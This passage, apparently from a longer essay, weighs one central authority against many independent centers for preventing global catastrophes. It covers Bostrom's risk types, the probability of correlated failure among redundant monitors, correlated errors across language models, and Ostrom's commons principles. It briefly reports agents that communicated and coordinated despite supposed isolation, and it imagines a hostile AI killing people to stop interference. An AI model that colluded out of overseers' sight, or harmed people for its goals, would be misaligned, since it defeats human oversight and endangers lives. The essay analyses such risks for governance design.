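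During the Cold War, technology made this less dangerous. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, thanks especially to submarines that the enemy could not find, so neither could expect to attack without retaliation. No higher authority imposed this. Bostrom argues that it depended on facts about submarines and missiles that could have been different. He adds that a race to build superintelligent AI could have the same structure, if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

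Many centers can contain a Type-2a danger if each feels secure without attacking, or if they can verify a binding agreement. Jebari and Adler also describe a proposal by the international relations scholar Daniel Deudney to slow down the means of destruction, separate their parts, and require several distinct authorities to agree before operating them, without merging the world into one state. Each added authority then makes an unjustified launch less likely. If three independent authorities must all consent, and each would wrongly consent one time in ten, the chance of an unjustified launch is one in a thousand. However, any one of them could also block a justified launch.

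**Type-2b, "worse global warming".** Many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom imagines an action that saves anyone who takes it a small fraction of their annual income, but destroys civilization if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent would tempt that many people. If the threshold were 1 percent, doubling people's altruism would raise it to 2 percent, which would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between those two figures.

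Many centers can tolerate missing some polluters, since emissions take time to build up and governments can punish polluters afterward. The danger is that too many centers let their own people keep polluting. Barrett (1999) warned that a decentralized or anarchic international system may be unable to sustain the best outcome in such problems, and that decentralization is fatal to the common good in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. However, states deal with each other repeatedly, and a polycentric order has shared rules that anarchy lacks, so his warning is strongest where nobody enforces those rules.

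Some Type-2b problems develop quickly. Bostrom also imagines a mob that kills anyone who refuses to join it and grows stronger with each recruit. That would call for early intervention, before the mob outgrew the nearest center's police.

**Type-0 threats ("surprising strangelets")** come from a technology with a hidden risk of destroying civilization by accident. The name refers to the remote possibility that a physics experiment could destroy the planet by converting ordinary matter into an exotic form. A real but less severe miscalculation occurred in 1954, when American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb contributed to the explosion, which they had assumed it would not.

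In a true Type-0 case, the people in charge would go ahead even if perfectly coordinated, because they would believe the benefits exceeded the risks. A single authority over everyone would not help if it accepted the same wrong calculation. Independent reviewers might help, since only one of them has to find the error.

But having many centers becomes dangerous if each may also *act* independently. Suppose 20 laboratories consider a ruinous experiment and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. Having many centers would help against Type-0 risks if each could examine a plan and none could carry it out over a serious objection, though someone would still have to decide which objections are serious.

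### Prevention, response and resilience

Bostrom's types mostly concern how a catastrophe begins. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, also look at what happens next. They distinguish three layers of defense. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or permanently preventing recovery. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

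p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that it finally causes extinction. (This p is the chance of extinction, unlike the p for a center's success above.) Halving any one of the three halves the result. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should usually be spread over all three layers, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

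Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not ask how many authorities should run each layer of defense, but the formulas for combining efforts suggest an answer. Preventing the malicious release of a pathogen is a weakest-link problem, because one center's failure can be enough to allow it. Responding to a release is much less so. One center can raise the alarm, another can find the treatment, and each outbreak that a third contains leaves fewer infections for everyone else to deal with. An epidemic is also what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a cascading risk, one that grows through many moderate steps, so it can be interrupted at many points. Early action matters most when growth is exponential. If cases double every three days, a center that reacts nine days sooner faces one-eighth as many.

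Resilience comes closest to a best-shot problem, since humanity continues if one sufficiently large group survives and rebuilds. If twenty isolated communities each had an independent one-in-five chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed is almost 99 percent. A world run from one place, with one food system and one emergency plan, would have fewer such chances. A single guardian could also build separate refuges, but it might make the same mistake in all of them.

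This pattern does not hold for every threat. For an asteroid, prevention is the best-shot problem, and responding to a large impact is almost useless because the damage is immediately global. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend putting resources into deflection and food security instead. Many centers can also respond badly. Jebari and Adler point out that during the COVID-19 pandemic, countries hoarded protective equipment and tests, closed borders counterproductively and withheld important data. A pathogen with a long incubation period could spread through all the centers before any of them noticed it.

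A hostile AI might weaken both of the later layers, response and resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider an AI system that unexpectedly learns very fast and kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its goals. The damage could grow in one large step, leaving little time to respond, and the system could look for survivors, so distance alone would not protect them. Having many centers would then be less of an advantage in these layers, and much more would depend on prevention.

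Resilience can also fall short of what Bostrom asks for. His hypothesis is about devastation, not extinction, so a defense that saves only a few thousand people in remote places fails by his standard even though it prevents extinction. Resilience is a good reason to want many centers, but it is no substitute for stopping the catastrophe earlier.

### The single ungoverned gap

The strongest argument for a single authority comes from a pathogen that can kill billions in one release, because any place without effective controls then endangers everyone. Some government will not install those controls, whether to protect privacy, to save money or because it has lost control of its territory. Bostrom concludes that it would be unacceptable for even one state to stay outside. In the formula, a state that does no policing has a p of zero, which makes the whole product zero however careful the other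 99 states are.

One response is to reduce the damage each breach can do. Bostrom himself says that a period of vulnerability ends when technology makes it affordable to stop the weapon from causing unacceptable damage. Cleaner indoor air, quick tests and rapid vaccine production might keep each infected person from infecting more than one other on average, so that outbreaks die out. A release would still kill people, but it would no longer be a global catastrophe. The world might then need only 95 of 100 jurisdictions to prevent a release, and the chance of survival would rise from 0.37 to above 0.999 even if no government became better at preventing one.

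This reply holds only while the defense exists and works, and the defense may not work against every weapon. Bostrom notes that there may never be affordable protection against nuclear explosions, and destruction could keep its advantage over defense even when technology has fully matured. The defense must also be in place before the first release, in poor countries as well as rich ones.

Another reply is that centers can cover the same territory. If two of them watch each of the 100 jurisdictions, each with an independent 0.99 chance of stopping an attack there, an attacker gets past both only once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that all 100 jurisdictions hold becomes

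(1 − 0.01²)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

That is much better than 0.37, though two centers that rely on the same data or AI model may well miss the same attack. Overlap also requires access. Foreign agencies can watch shipments, purchases and wastewater near a border, but a closed state can keep them out of its laboratories, so its territory has no second layer where it most needs one.

Another option may be to reduce the number of links. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine. If each provider has a 0.99 chance of stopping a dangerous order, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 with five providers and 0.37 with 100. But this works only if the weapon needs something that few places can supply, and the bomb in the easy-nukes scenario does not.

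A world government would face the same problem, because it would still have to police every district and laboratory through officials who make mistakes and can be bribed. If it had 100 districts and a 0.99 chance of success in each, its chance of succeeding in all of them would be the same 0.37. It would, however, be better able to force a state that refuses controls to accept them. If one jurisdiction's chance of success is close to zero, raising it improves the overall chance more than any improvement the well-run jurisdictions can make to their own.

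The gap argument is therefore an argument for some way of dealing with holdouts, and it supports having a single ruler only if nothing else can deal with them. Jebari and Adler argue that a world system of governance would lower most extinction risks. They include everything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a world state with a monopoly on force, and consider these forms quite similar for this purpose. That is plausible for great-power war or cooperation in a pandemic, where most governments would have their own reasons to take part. It is much less plausible for the single-release pathogen, because a voluntary union has no power over a country that never joins.

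The remaining argument is serious, but it applies only when one breach is enough to cause catastrophe, defenses cannot limit the damage, the materials are everywhere, and outsiders cannot intervene in a state that refuses to act. Nobody knows whether technology will ever produce such a case. If it does, many centers would fail unless their coverage was nearly universal and they coerced holdouts.

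### What the commons can teach about catastrophe

Most of Elinor Ostrom's evidence comes from shared resources that easily survive a single violation. The community can find the culprit, impose a fine and adjust its rules before the next season.

In some cases a few violations may even be useful. Farmers in Mula, a city in Spain, governed their own irrigation and put those who broke the bylaws on trial. *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, which draws on those trials, argues that allowing some theft could make the community better off, because a farmer without the cash to buy water could still save his fruit trees. No similar argument would justify tolerating the occasional release of a deadly pathogen.

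*Revisiting the Commons*, by Elinor Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, places large resources that depend on international cooperation, such as shared river basins and large marine ecosystems, among the most difficult challenges. Nearly a decade later, Ostrom (2008) again observed in *Challenge of Common Pool Resources* that effective governance had proved harder to establish globally than locally.

Even these difficult cases usually get worse gradually, which gives people time to notice a failure and correct it. The evidence from the commons is therefore most relevant to summation problems and to attacks that do limited damage. It offers little guidance on achieving a failure rate of one in 10,000 across 100 jurisdictions when humanity might not recover from a single failure.

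## Overlap between centers and the risk that they fail together

Polycentric theorists consider overlapping responsibilities a strength, partly because one center can catch what another misses. But separate centers often make the same mistakes, and AI centers could be especially prone to this because many AI systems learn from similar data and run on the same equipment.

### The case for duplication

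The reformers who wanted to merge America's metropolitan governments saw duplication as waste. Martin Landau, a political scientist, defended it in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with a flight on which an airliner had a rudder problem and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau wrote that an airliner is reliable and adaptable because it is very redundant. He thought specialists in public administration were aiming for the opposite, an organization of precisely connected units with nothing to spare, which works only if every unit works perfectly.

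Landau took his mathematics from John von Neumann, who had wanted to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes von Neumann's solution, which was to feed the same information into several identical machines and accept the majority answer. The combined system could then be more reliable than any of its parts. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (Acquisition Talk, 2022), a blog post on military procurement, quotes Landau's conclusion that in government "arithmetic increases in redundancy" yield "geometric increases in reliability". If one unit fails once in a hundred times, two fail together once in 10,000 and three once in a million, so each extra unit divides the risk by a hundred for about the same cost as the one before.

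Duplication also helps people notice mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) recounts that Landau regarded every plan an agency carries out as an experiment. An experiment needs a comparison, so he wanted agencies to try several competing plans separately and at the same time. An organization with the bare minimum of parts could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk gives the example of rocket launches, for which the US Defense Department was paying an average of over $400 million per launch. It became clear that a launch to low orbit could cost less than $100 million only after SpaceX had built a competing rocket.

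Both arguments apply to a polycentric defense. If one center misses an outbreak, another may catch it, and everyone can then see that the first center's methods need work. A single guardian could run several detection systems, but outsiders could not compare its decisions with those of an equal.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

If two monitors watch each of the 100 jurisdictions, and each monitor independently misses an attack with probability 0.01, all 100 hold with probability 0.99, as calculated earlier.

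This calculation holds only if the centers fail independently. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 swerved off course 39 seconds into its first flight and broke up. Downer explains that its guidance software had produced a number too big for the system to handle, so the computer shut down and passed control to an identical backup, which shut down a few milliseconds later for the same reason.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several units fail at once from one shared cause. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic defect, which in Ariane's case was the number that was too big. The coupling factor is whatever makes several units vulnerable to that defect, which here was the identical software. Other coupling factors include the same hardware,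 staff, procedures and location.

The usual way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause. The original model uses rates of failure over time, but the same reasoning works for a monitor that misses an attack with probability q:

P(both miss) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, which defeats both monitors at once. The second is the chance that both happen to fail for reasons of their own. If a tenth of each monitor's failures are shared, then

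P(both miss) ≈ 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

and the chance that all 100 jurisdictions hold is

(1 − 0.001081)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The chance of a breach somewhere has risen from 1 percent to 10 percent, although neither monitor has become worse. Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared term, and adding more monitors of the same kind does not reduce that term. The table gives, for different values of β, the chance that all 100 jurisdictions hold.

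| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two monitors each | Three monitors each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | Over 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

For industrial safety equipment, Rausand and Lundteigen cite a standard checklist that gives values of β between 1 and 10 percent for sensors, and an older one that goes up to 30 percent. Critics find the scores behind the standard checklist somewhat arbitrary. These values come from judgments about physical equipment, and AI monitors may not fall in the same range.

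The model assumes that a common cause defeats every monitor, so it is too pessimistic when a third monitor differs from the other two. It also treats misses as accidents, so it is too optimistic when an attacker deliberately looks for the shared blind spot. An attacker who finds it can exploit it again wherever the same systems are in use.

The calculation also assumes that jurisdictions fail independently. Suppose instead that each has only one monitor and that all 100 monitors are identical, so that in the extreme case they all succeed or all fail together. The chance that all 100 jurisdictions hold is then 0.99, compared with 0.37 if they fail independently. But identical monitors do the most harm when the world could survive a few separate failures. If it can survive a threat as long as 95 jurisdictions hold, the chance of disaster rises from about 0.0005 to 0.01, an almost twentyfold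 increase.

### Many centers that decide alike

Structural polycentricity is the spread of formal authority over several centers. Behavioral diversity is how differently those centers decide when they face the same situation. Ten countries could each set up an independent monitoring agency with its own laws and budget, but if all ten agencies used the same licensed AI model, they would have full structural polycentricity and very little behavioral diversity. Even when a treaty creates separate centers, only tests can show how differently they behave.

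*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence, covering over 350 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The study compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, using only questions that both models got wrong. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, which had more answer choices, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

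Models from the same developer, or with the same basic architecture, shared more errors. But accurate models also made similar errors when they came from different developers and had different architectures. Progress may therefore not solve the problem, because the systems that careful governments would most want to use may also be the most alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

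They also tested what happens when one model grades another. The grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. In the disease watch described earlier, a review panel uses its own AI system to inspect the other centers' records. If this system shared the other centers' blind spots, it could fail to recognize their mistakes and approve them.

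Another of their tests more closely resembles a world of many centers. In a simulated job market, each firm ranked applicants with a language model picked at random and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of this agreement was error, but applicants still had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

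More recent results support this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 independent models were each right only 70 percent of the time, a majority of them would be right about 95 percent of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. This is a reason for a monitoring system to start an investigation when a single center raises an alarm, instead of waiting for most centers to agree.

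Forecasting is closer to the work of a protective AI system than answering legal questions is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. It was about as high after excluding questions whose answers might have leaked into the models' training data. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that figure comes from other research, so the comparison is loose. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

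If two monitors' misses had a correlation of 0.77, the average in that study, the chance that both miss an attack would be 0.01² + 0.77 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0077. The probability that all 100 jurisdictions hold would then be 0.46, not much better than the 0.37 with one monitor each. This is only an illustration, because misses of rare attacks may have a higher or lower correlation than errors in ordinary forecasts.

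The evidence on open-ended tasks is weaker. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave over 70 models 100 requests with no single right answer, and reported that different models often gave very similar responses. In their best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated that example with 15 newer models. About 80 percent of the responses used the river, but the rest were spread over dozens of other images. They also found that the original measure counted many responses with different ideas as similar just because they answered the same request. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this. Nobody had collected human responses to compare, so they left the question of a hivemind open.

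A version of their criticism also applies to the multiple-choice studies. A well-written wrong answer attracts people as well as machines, and two systems can easily share more wrong answers than random guessing would produce. The studies give good reason to reject the assumption that AI systems from different companies fail independently, but they do not establish how much more alike AI centers would be than human agencies whose staff went to the same schools. None of the studies measured how often two systems miss the same real attack.

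### Shared supplies and private channels

Shared training data is probably the hardest cause of joint failure to remove. Developers train on much of the same public text, and a type of attack that nobody has written about will be missing from all of their training data. They may also use one model's output to train another, which passes on the first model's mistakes.

Centers can also fail together because they depend on the same physical supplies. A few companies design and make most of the advanced chips used for AI, and a few cloud companies own much of the computing power. A power failure, a trade embargo or a flaw in widely used software could therefore disable centers that have no legal connection with each other. People notice an outage and can switch to slower methods, but when centers share a blind spot because they use the same data, every system keeps running and every report is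 reassuring. A hidden flaw planted in a common supplier's software can combine the two dangers, because centers would notice nothing until the attacker used it.

Monitors can also lose their independence by communicating. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) from a single developer had communicated and acted together the month before, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. This matters for any arrangement that relies on AI systems checking each other, because the isolation they were designed to have may fail in practice.

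The agents had one developer, so the incident is not evidence that systems from different developers would cooperate in the same way. Such systems might have conflicting instructions or no reason to trust each other, but they might also communicate easily, since they can all read ordinary language and may have access to the same channels. Studies of shared errors cannot settle whether they would cooperate, because two systems that make the same mistake would not necessarily help each other break the rules. Where rival states or companies supply the systems, someone would have to test them together to find out.

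There is some evidence that models can differ in how they use authority. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) reports simulations of AI-run centers in which one model took advantage of the center's members more often than another model from the same developer did in matched situations.

### How connections help and harm

Centers that had less to do with each other could stay more independent, but they could not help each other. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, describe the world's societies, economies and ecosystems as a complex adaptive network, in which the parts respond to one another and nobody controls the whole. A small change, such as the collapse of a bank, can spread and grow until it affects everyone, often with little warning. They cite the economist Andy Haldane's observation that two banks may look identical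 but do very different amounts of damage when they fail, because they are connected differently to the rest of the network.

Fisher and Sandberg consider cooperation and coordination necessary for governing catastrophic risks, since governments can rarely respond quickly and flexibly without them. They do not conclude that centers should cut their connections, but they do support keeping some essential supplies separate. Urban farms and local sources of water and power, for example, are less vulnerable to a breakdown at one point than a fully centralized supply.

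A connection that lets two parts of a system back each other up can also make them fail together. Aircraft have crossfeed valves so that engines can share fuel if one side runs short. In 2001, an Airbus A330 on its way to Lisbon leaked fuel near one engine until neither engine had any left, and Downer traces the leak to a faulty crossfeed valve. The crew glided the plane 115 miles to a landing in the Azores.

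In the disease watch, the exchange of alerts connects the centers. Suppose that one company's system raises a false alarm, and systems in four other countries treat the alert as evidence and become more likely to find signs of an outbreak in their own data. The international health body then receives five reports that all come from one mistake. It could prevent this by asking every center to record its own assessment before it sees anyone else's, though this would cause some delay.

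Mutual adjustment can reduce diversity even when nothing goes wrong. Fisher and Sandberg mention Balinese rice farmers who have survived centuries of politics and war partly by following a simple rule of copying the most successful neighbor. Polycentric theorists value this kind of learning, but if every country copies the detection method with the best record, they will all have the same blind spot.

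A protective AI system may itself be dangerous, in which case a backup adds to the risk it is meant to reduce. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With four engines, all of them are very unlikely to fail, but more engines can explode. The chance of losing the plane is about 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four. Boeing has used the same reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines. A monitor that can only send an alert resembles an engine that fails quietly. One that can use force, like the parts of the active shield, may resemble an engine that explodes.

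### What independence would cost

According to the blog Right Attitudes (2020), Airbus planes with electronic controls have five flight control computers, any one of which can fly the aircraft. The three main computers and the two backups use different processors from different suppliers, and different teams wrote their software in different programming languages. A polycentric defense could likewise require neighboring centers to use AI systems from different developers, with different training data, chips and cloud providers. Each requirement means paying for development twice, and some may be impossible to meet where only one supplier exists.

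Even this would not make the centers fully independent. Downer reports that experiments have found separately designed systems safer than identical ones, but less safe than they would be if they were truly independent. Designers with similar training tend to converge on similar solutions, and they share ideas about which conditions are normal. For example, if every engine can cope with birds of up to four pounds, a 20-pound swan threatens all of them, however much their designs differ. Choosing language models from different developers also removes only part of the overlap. In one of the data sets that Kim and colleagues used, pairs of models with different developers and architectures still gave the same wrong answer, on average, to about 40 percent of the questions both got wrong, three times the rate expected by chance.

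Using different sources of information may do more to keep centers from failing together than using different software. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite signals, so conditions that disrupt one instrument may not affect the others. A disease monitoring program could have one AI system read clinic records, another analyze wastewater, and a third look for suspicious purchases of laboratory equipment. It could also have doctors report what they see without consulting any AI. People can respond inventively to situations that no designer expected, as the crew of Apollo 13 did. But they are poor at watching for very rare events, because the work is boring and gives them little practice for an emergency.

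Buyers would sometimes have to choose a worse system to reduce the risk of shared failures. Suppose the best available monitor misses 1 percent of attacks, and two copies of it share half their failures. Both copies miss an attack with probability 0.005, and all 100 jurisdictions hold with probability of about 0.6. If a rival that misses 3 percent of attacks for unrelated reasons replaces one copy, both monitors miss with probability 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, and the chance that all 100 hold rises to 0.97. Each center acting alone would still prefer the best monitor, so the centers would need to agree on who uses which.

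They would also have to find out whether the rival's failures are unrelated to those of the first system. Testing each system separately cannot show this, so testers would have to run the same simulated attacks against both and count how often both miss. If the true rate of joint misses is one in a thousand, a few thousand trials should reveal it. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials with no joint misses, and even that result might not hold for real attacks, which may not resemble any of the simulated ones.

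Diverse monitors will disagree more, and someone has to decide which to believe. Downer points out that the device or person managing a set of backups can become the single point of failure that the backups were meant to remove. In 1989, the crew of an airliner with one damaged engine shut down the good one by mistake, and the plane crashed at Kegworth in England, killing 47 people. The international body that confirms alerts in the disease watch would be in a similar position, so a second laboratory network might need to be able to challenge its verdicts.

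Letting any one monitor trigger a response would avoid this dependence but produce more false alarms. If each of 200 monitors raises a false alarm on 1 percent of days, there will be an average of two a day. If the 200 were 100 identical pairs, both monitors in a pair would raise the same false alarms, leaving an average of one a day to investigate. A false alarm about a disease may take a few days of laboratory work to resolve, but if the response is to use a weapon, a false alarm can be catastrophic. Downer cites Scott Sagan's finding that false signals from safety devices and backup systems in the American missile-warning network nearly started nuclear wars.

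## Shared rules, monitoring and penalties

Before two monitors disagree about an attack, the centers need to have decided how many monitors must agree, who may test the monitors, and what happens to a center that refuses a test. Vincent Ostrom's definition of a polycentric order includes a general system of rules, but it does not explain why centers would follow the rules when they would gain by breaking them. The best evidence on that question comes from Elinor Ostrom's field research on shared resources.

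### The eight design principles

In *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom (1990) compared shared resources that their users had governed successfully with others where self-government had failed. The successes included mountain pastures in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest of the successful institutions was over 100 years old and the oldest over 1,000.

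She began by looking for specific rules that the survivors had in common. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, a book that Ingram and Hong (2009) edited, she recalls spending weeks on this and finding none. The survivors turned out to share something more general, which she called design principles:

1. **Clear boundaries.** People know where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. **Proportionality.** What users may take fits local conditions and matches the labor, materials or money they put in.
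3. **Collective choice.** Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. **Monitoring.** Those who check the resource and the users' conduct are users themselves, or answer to the users.
5. **Graduated sanctions.** Penalties depend on how serious the offense is and on its circumstances, and usually start low.
6. **Conflict resolution.** Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
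7. **The right to organize.** Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. **Nested enterprises.** In large systems, small organizations handle local matters and larger ones handle what connects them.

### How the principles work on an irrigation ditch

In the Taos Valley of New Mexico, farmers share water through acequias, community irrigation systems that migrants from Spain established using many designs from home. According to Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, each member's share of the water and the upkeep in a normal year depends on how much land the member owns, but in a drought the members change the formula for dividing the water so that everyone gets enough to survive.

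The farmers irrigate one section of the system at a time, so everyone knows where the water should be, and a farmer who takes it out of turn does so in front of the neighbors. The next farmer in line has an obvious reason to watch. Monitoring takes almost no extra effort because it is a by-product of watering the fields, but it depends on clear boundaries and shares, since a neighbor who doesn't know whose turn it is cannot recognize a theft.

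For penalties, the better evidence comes from Spain. Stealing water in a dry season could save a farmer's whole crop, yet Ostrom found that the fines in her successful cases were rarely more than a small fraction of what a rule-breaker stood to gain. This should not work if people care only about money. Someone who would gain G from a theft, and who faces a fine F with probability p, profits whenever

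G > pF

If the fine is a tenth of the gain, theft is profitable even when the guard catches every thief. Ostrom had spent 15 years studying police departments and knew the economic research on deterrence, so the low fines puzzled her.

Her explanation, in the chapter for Ingram and Hong, is that the first penalty works mainly by informing the offender, who may have made a mistake or been in difficulty. A small fine shows that somebody noticed, and would probably notice if others cheated too. It also shows that the neighbors still trust the offender and want only a token in return. Most users are willing to follow a burdensome rule as long as most others do, so if an offense passes without comment, more and more people may stop complying.

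Penalties create disputes because a fined farmer may think the guard made a mistake, or may interpret the rule differently. If farmers can easily contest a fine, the dispute need not destroy the trust that the low fines depend on. Disputes between whole acequias have gone to outside courts under several national regimes. Cox and colleagues report that some of today's water-sharing agreements are based on settlements that territorial probate courts reached more than a century ago.

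### How well the principles have held up

Cox and colleagues collected 91 studies that explicitly or implicitly evaluated the principles, and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average score was 3.73. The nine studies that argued mainly from theory averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism did not come from fieldwork.

They also split three of the principles into two parts each, then coded 77 individual cases for success or failure and for the presence of each principle. The totals differ from row to row because many of the case descriptions did not mention some of the principles.

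| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Collective choice | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
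| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Right to organize | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The most useful comparison for AI is between the two rows on monitoring. Having monitors helped, but having monitors who answered to the users was almost always accompanied by success. In Nepal's Jylachitti forest, households hired, paid and supervised two guards. In the Dhulkhel forest, also in Nepal, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

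The figures are correlations, and causation may sometimes run the other way. A study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards when a forest is already in poor condition. The people who described the cases also knew how each had turned out, which may have affected what they noticed.

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases with a stricter definition of success, which excluded places where the resource survived but the users were in conflict. Successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the 11 components, and unsuccessful cases had 4.3. No single component was enough for success. The success rate was zero in fisheries, 20 percent in forests and 30 percent in irrigation when fewer than six components were present, and at least 83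 percent in all three when more than nine were.

In their reviews, Cox and colleagues found only moderate support for graduated sanctions, while Baggio and colleagues considered them the most important addition to rules that fit local conditions and reward contributions fairly. Only 27 of the recoded cases had complete information, so the ranking is much less certain than the general finding that the principles work in combination.

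Some critics doubt that penalties do much to sustain a commons. People in Nkayi, a district in Zimbabwe, preferred spending time reaching a consensus to imposing penalties, and the village that managed its water best also had thriving savings clubs, church groups and social events. If a commons depends mainly on relationships like these, rival governments and the AI systems they run would have trouble reproducing them.

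Cox and colleagues did not study large systems beyond the community level. They thought several principles, including proportionality, conflict resolution and nesting, could plausibly apply at higher levels, but they remained uncertain. There is therefore good evidence that the principles describe durable local commons, but no comparable evidence that they would sustain a worldwide defense.

### Applying the principles to protective AI systems

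Garrido-Merchán has restated all eight principles for communities that share AI resources. Monitoring, for example, becomes auditing where data came from, how models behave, and how much computing power and energy they use. A defense against catastrophe also has to deal with unwilling participants, and a membership boundary doesn't remove the danger they pose. Farmers who share an irrigation ditch can prevent the harm from people who won't follow the rules by keeping them out, but a state kept out of the disease watch still has its laboratories, and the members know less about them. The watch would have to press reluctant states to join, rather than limit membership as a fishery does.

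Membership is also harder to define for AI systems than for farmers. Members would need a register of which model each center runs, on whose computers and with what powers, updated whenever a developer changes the model. Baggio and colleagues found that clear rules about who belongs matter most when a resource moves, like tuna, and that monitoring matters more when it stays put, like a forest. By analogy, data centers suit monitoring, while a trained model calls for strict rules about who may hold it, because anyone who has the file can copy it.

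The principle that members should benefit in proportion to what they contribute applies only partly here. Members could reasonably expect that whoever shares data receives alerts, and that rich members pay more. But in a weakest-link problem, where everyone's safety depends on the least protected member, the member that contributes least may be the one that most needs help. Denying test kits to a country with careless laboratories would be fair under the rules of a shared irrigation system, but it would endanger everyone.

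Lack of knowledge makes collective choice difficult for protective AI systems. Local users of an irrigation ditch make good rules because they know it better than any distant official and notice first when conditions change. Protective AI systems affect billions of people who have never seen one, while only a few developers know them in detail, and even they cannot fully explain why a model made a particular decision. If the developers write the rules, those affected lose their say, but a public assembly may approve provisions it doesn't understand. Cox and colleagues describe a related failure in villages where collective choice existed on paper but powerful locals or outside bureaucrats had taken it over.

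A partial remedy would be to divide the questions between laypeople and specialists. People who cannot read a model's code can still decide how many false alarms they will accept, what data a monitor may collect about them, and whether it may ever act without a human decision. Specialists would then have to show that a system stays within those limits. This works only if someone other than the developer can check the evidence.

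Graduated sanctions would be absurd for the release of a deadly pathogen, since people might not survive the first violation. They can still apply to earlier and smaller violations, such as a late report, a missing record or a refused inspection. In the disease watch, the first penalty might be a published notice with a deadline to correct the fault. Later penalties could be extra inspections at the offender's expense, then loss of its vote, then loss of shared data and supplies.

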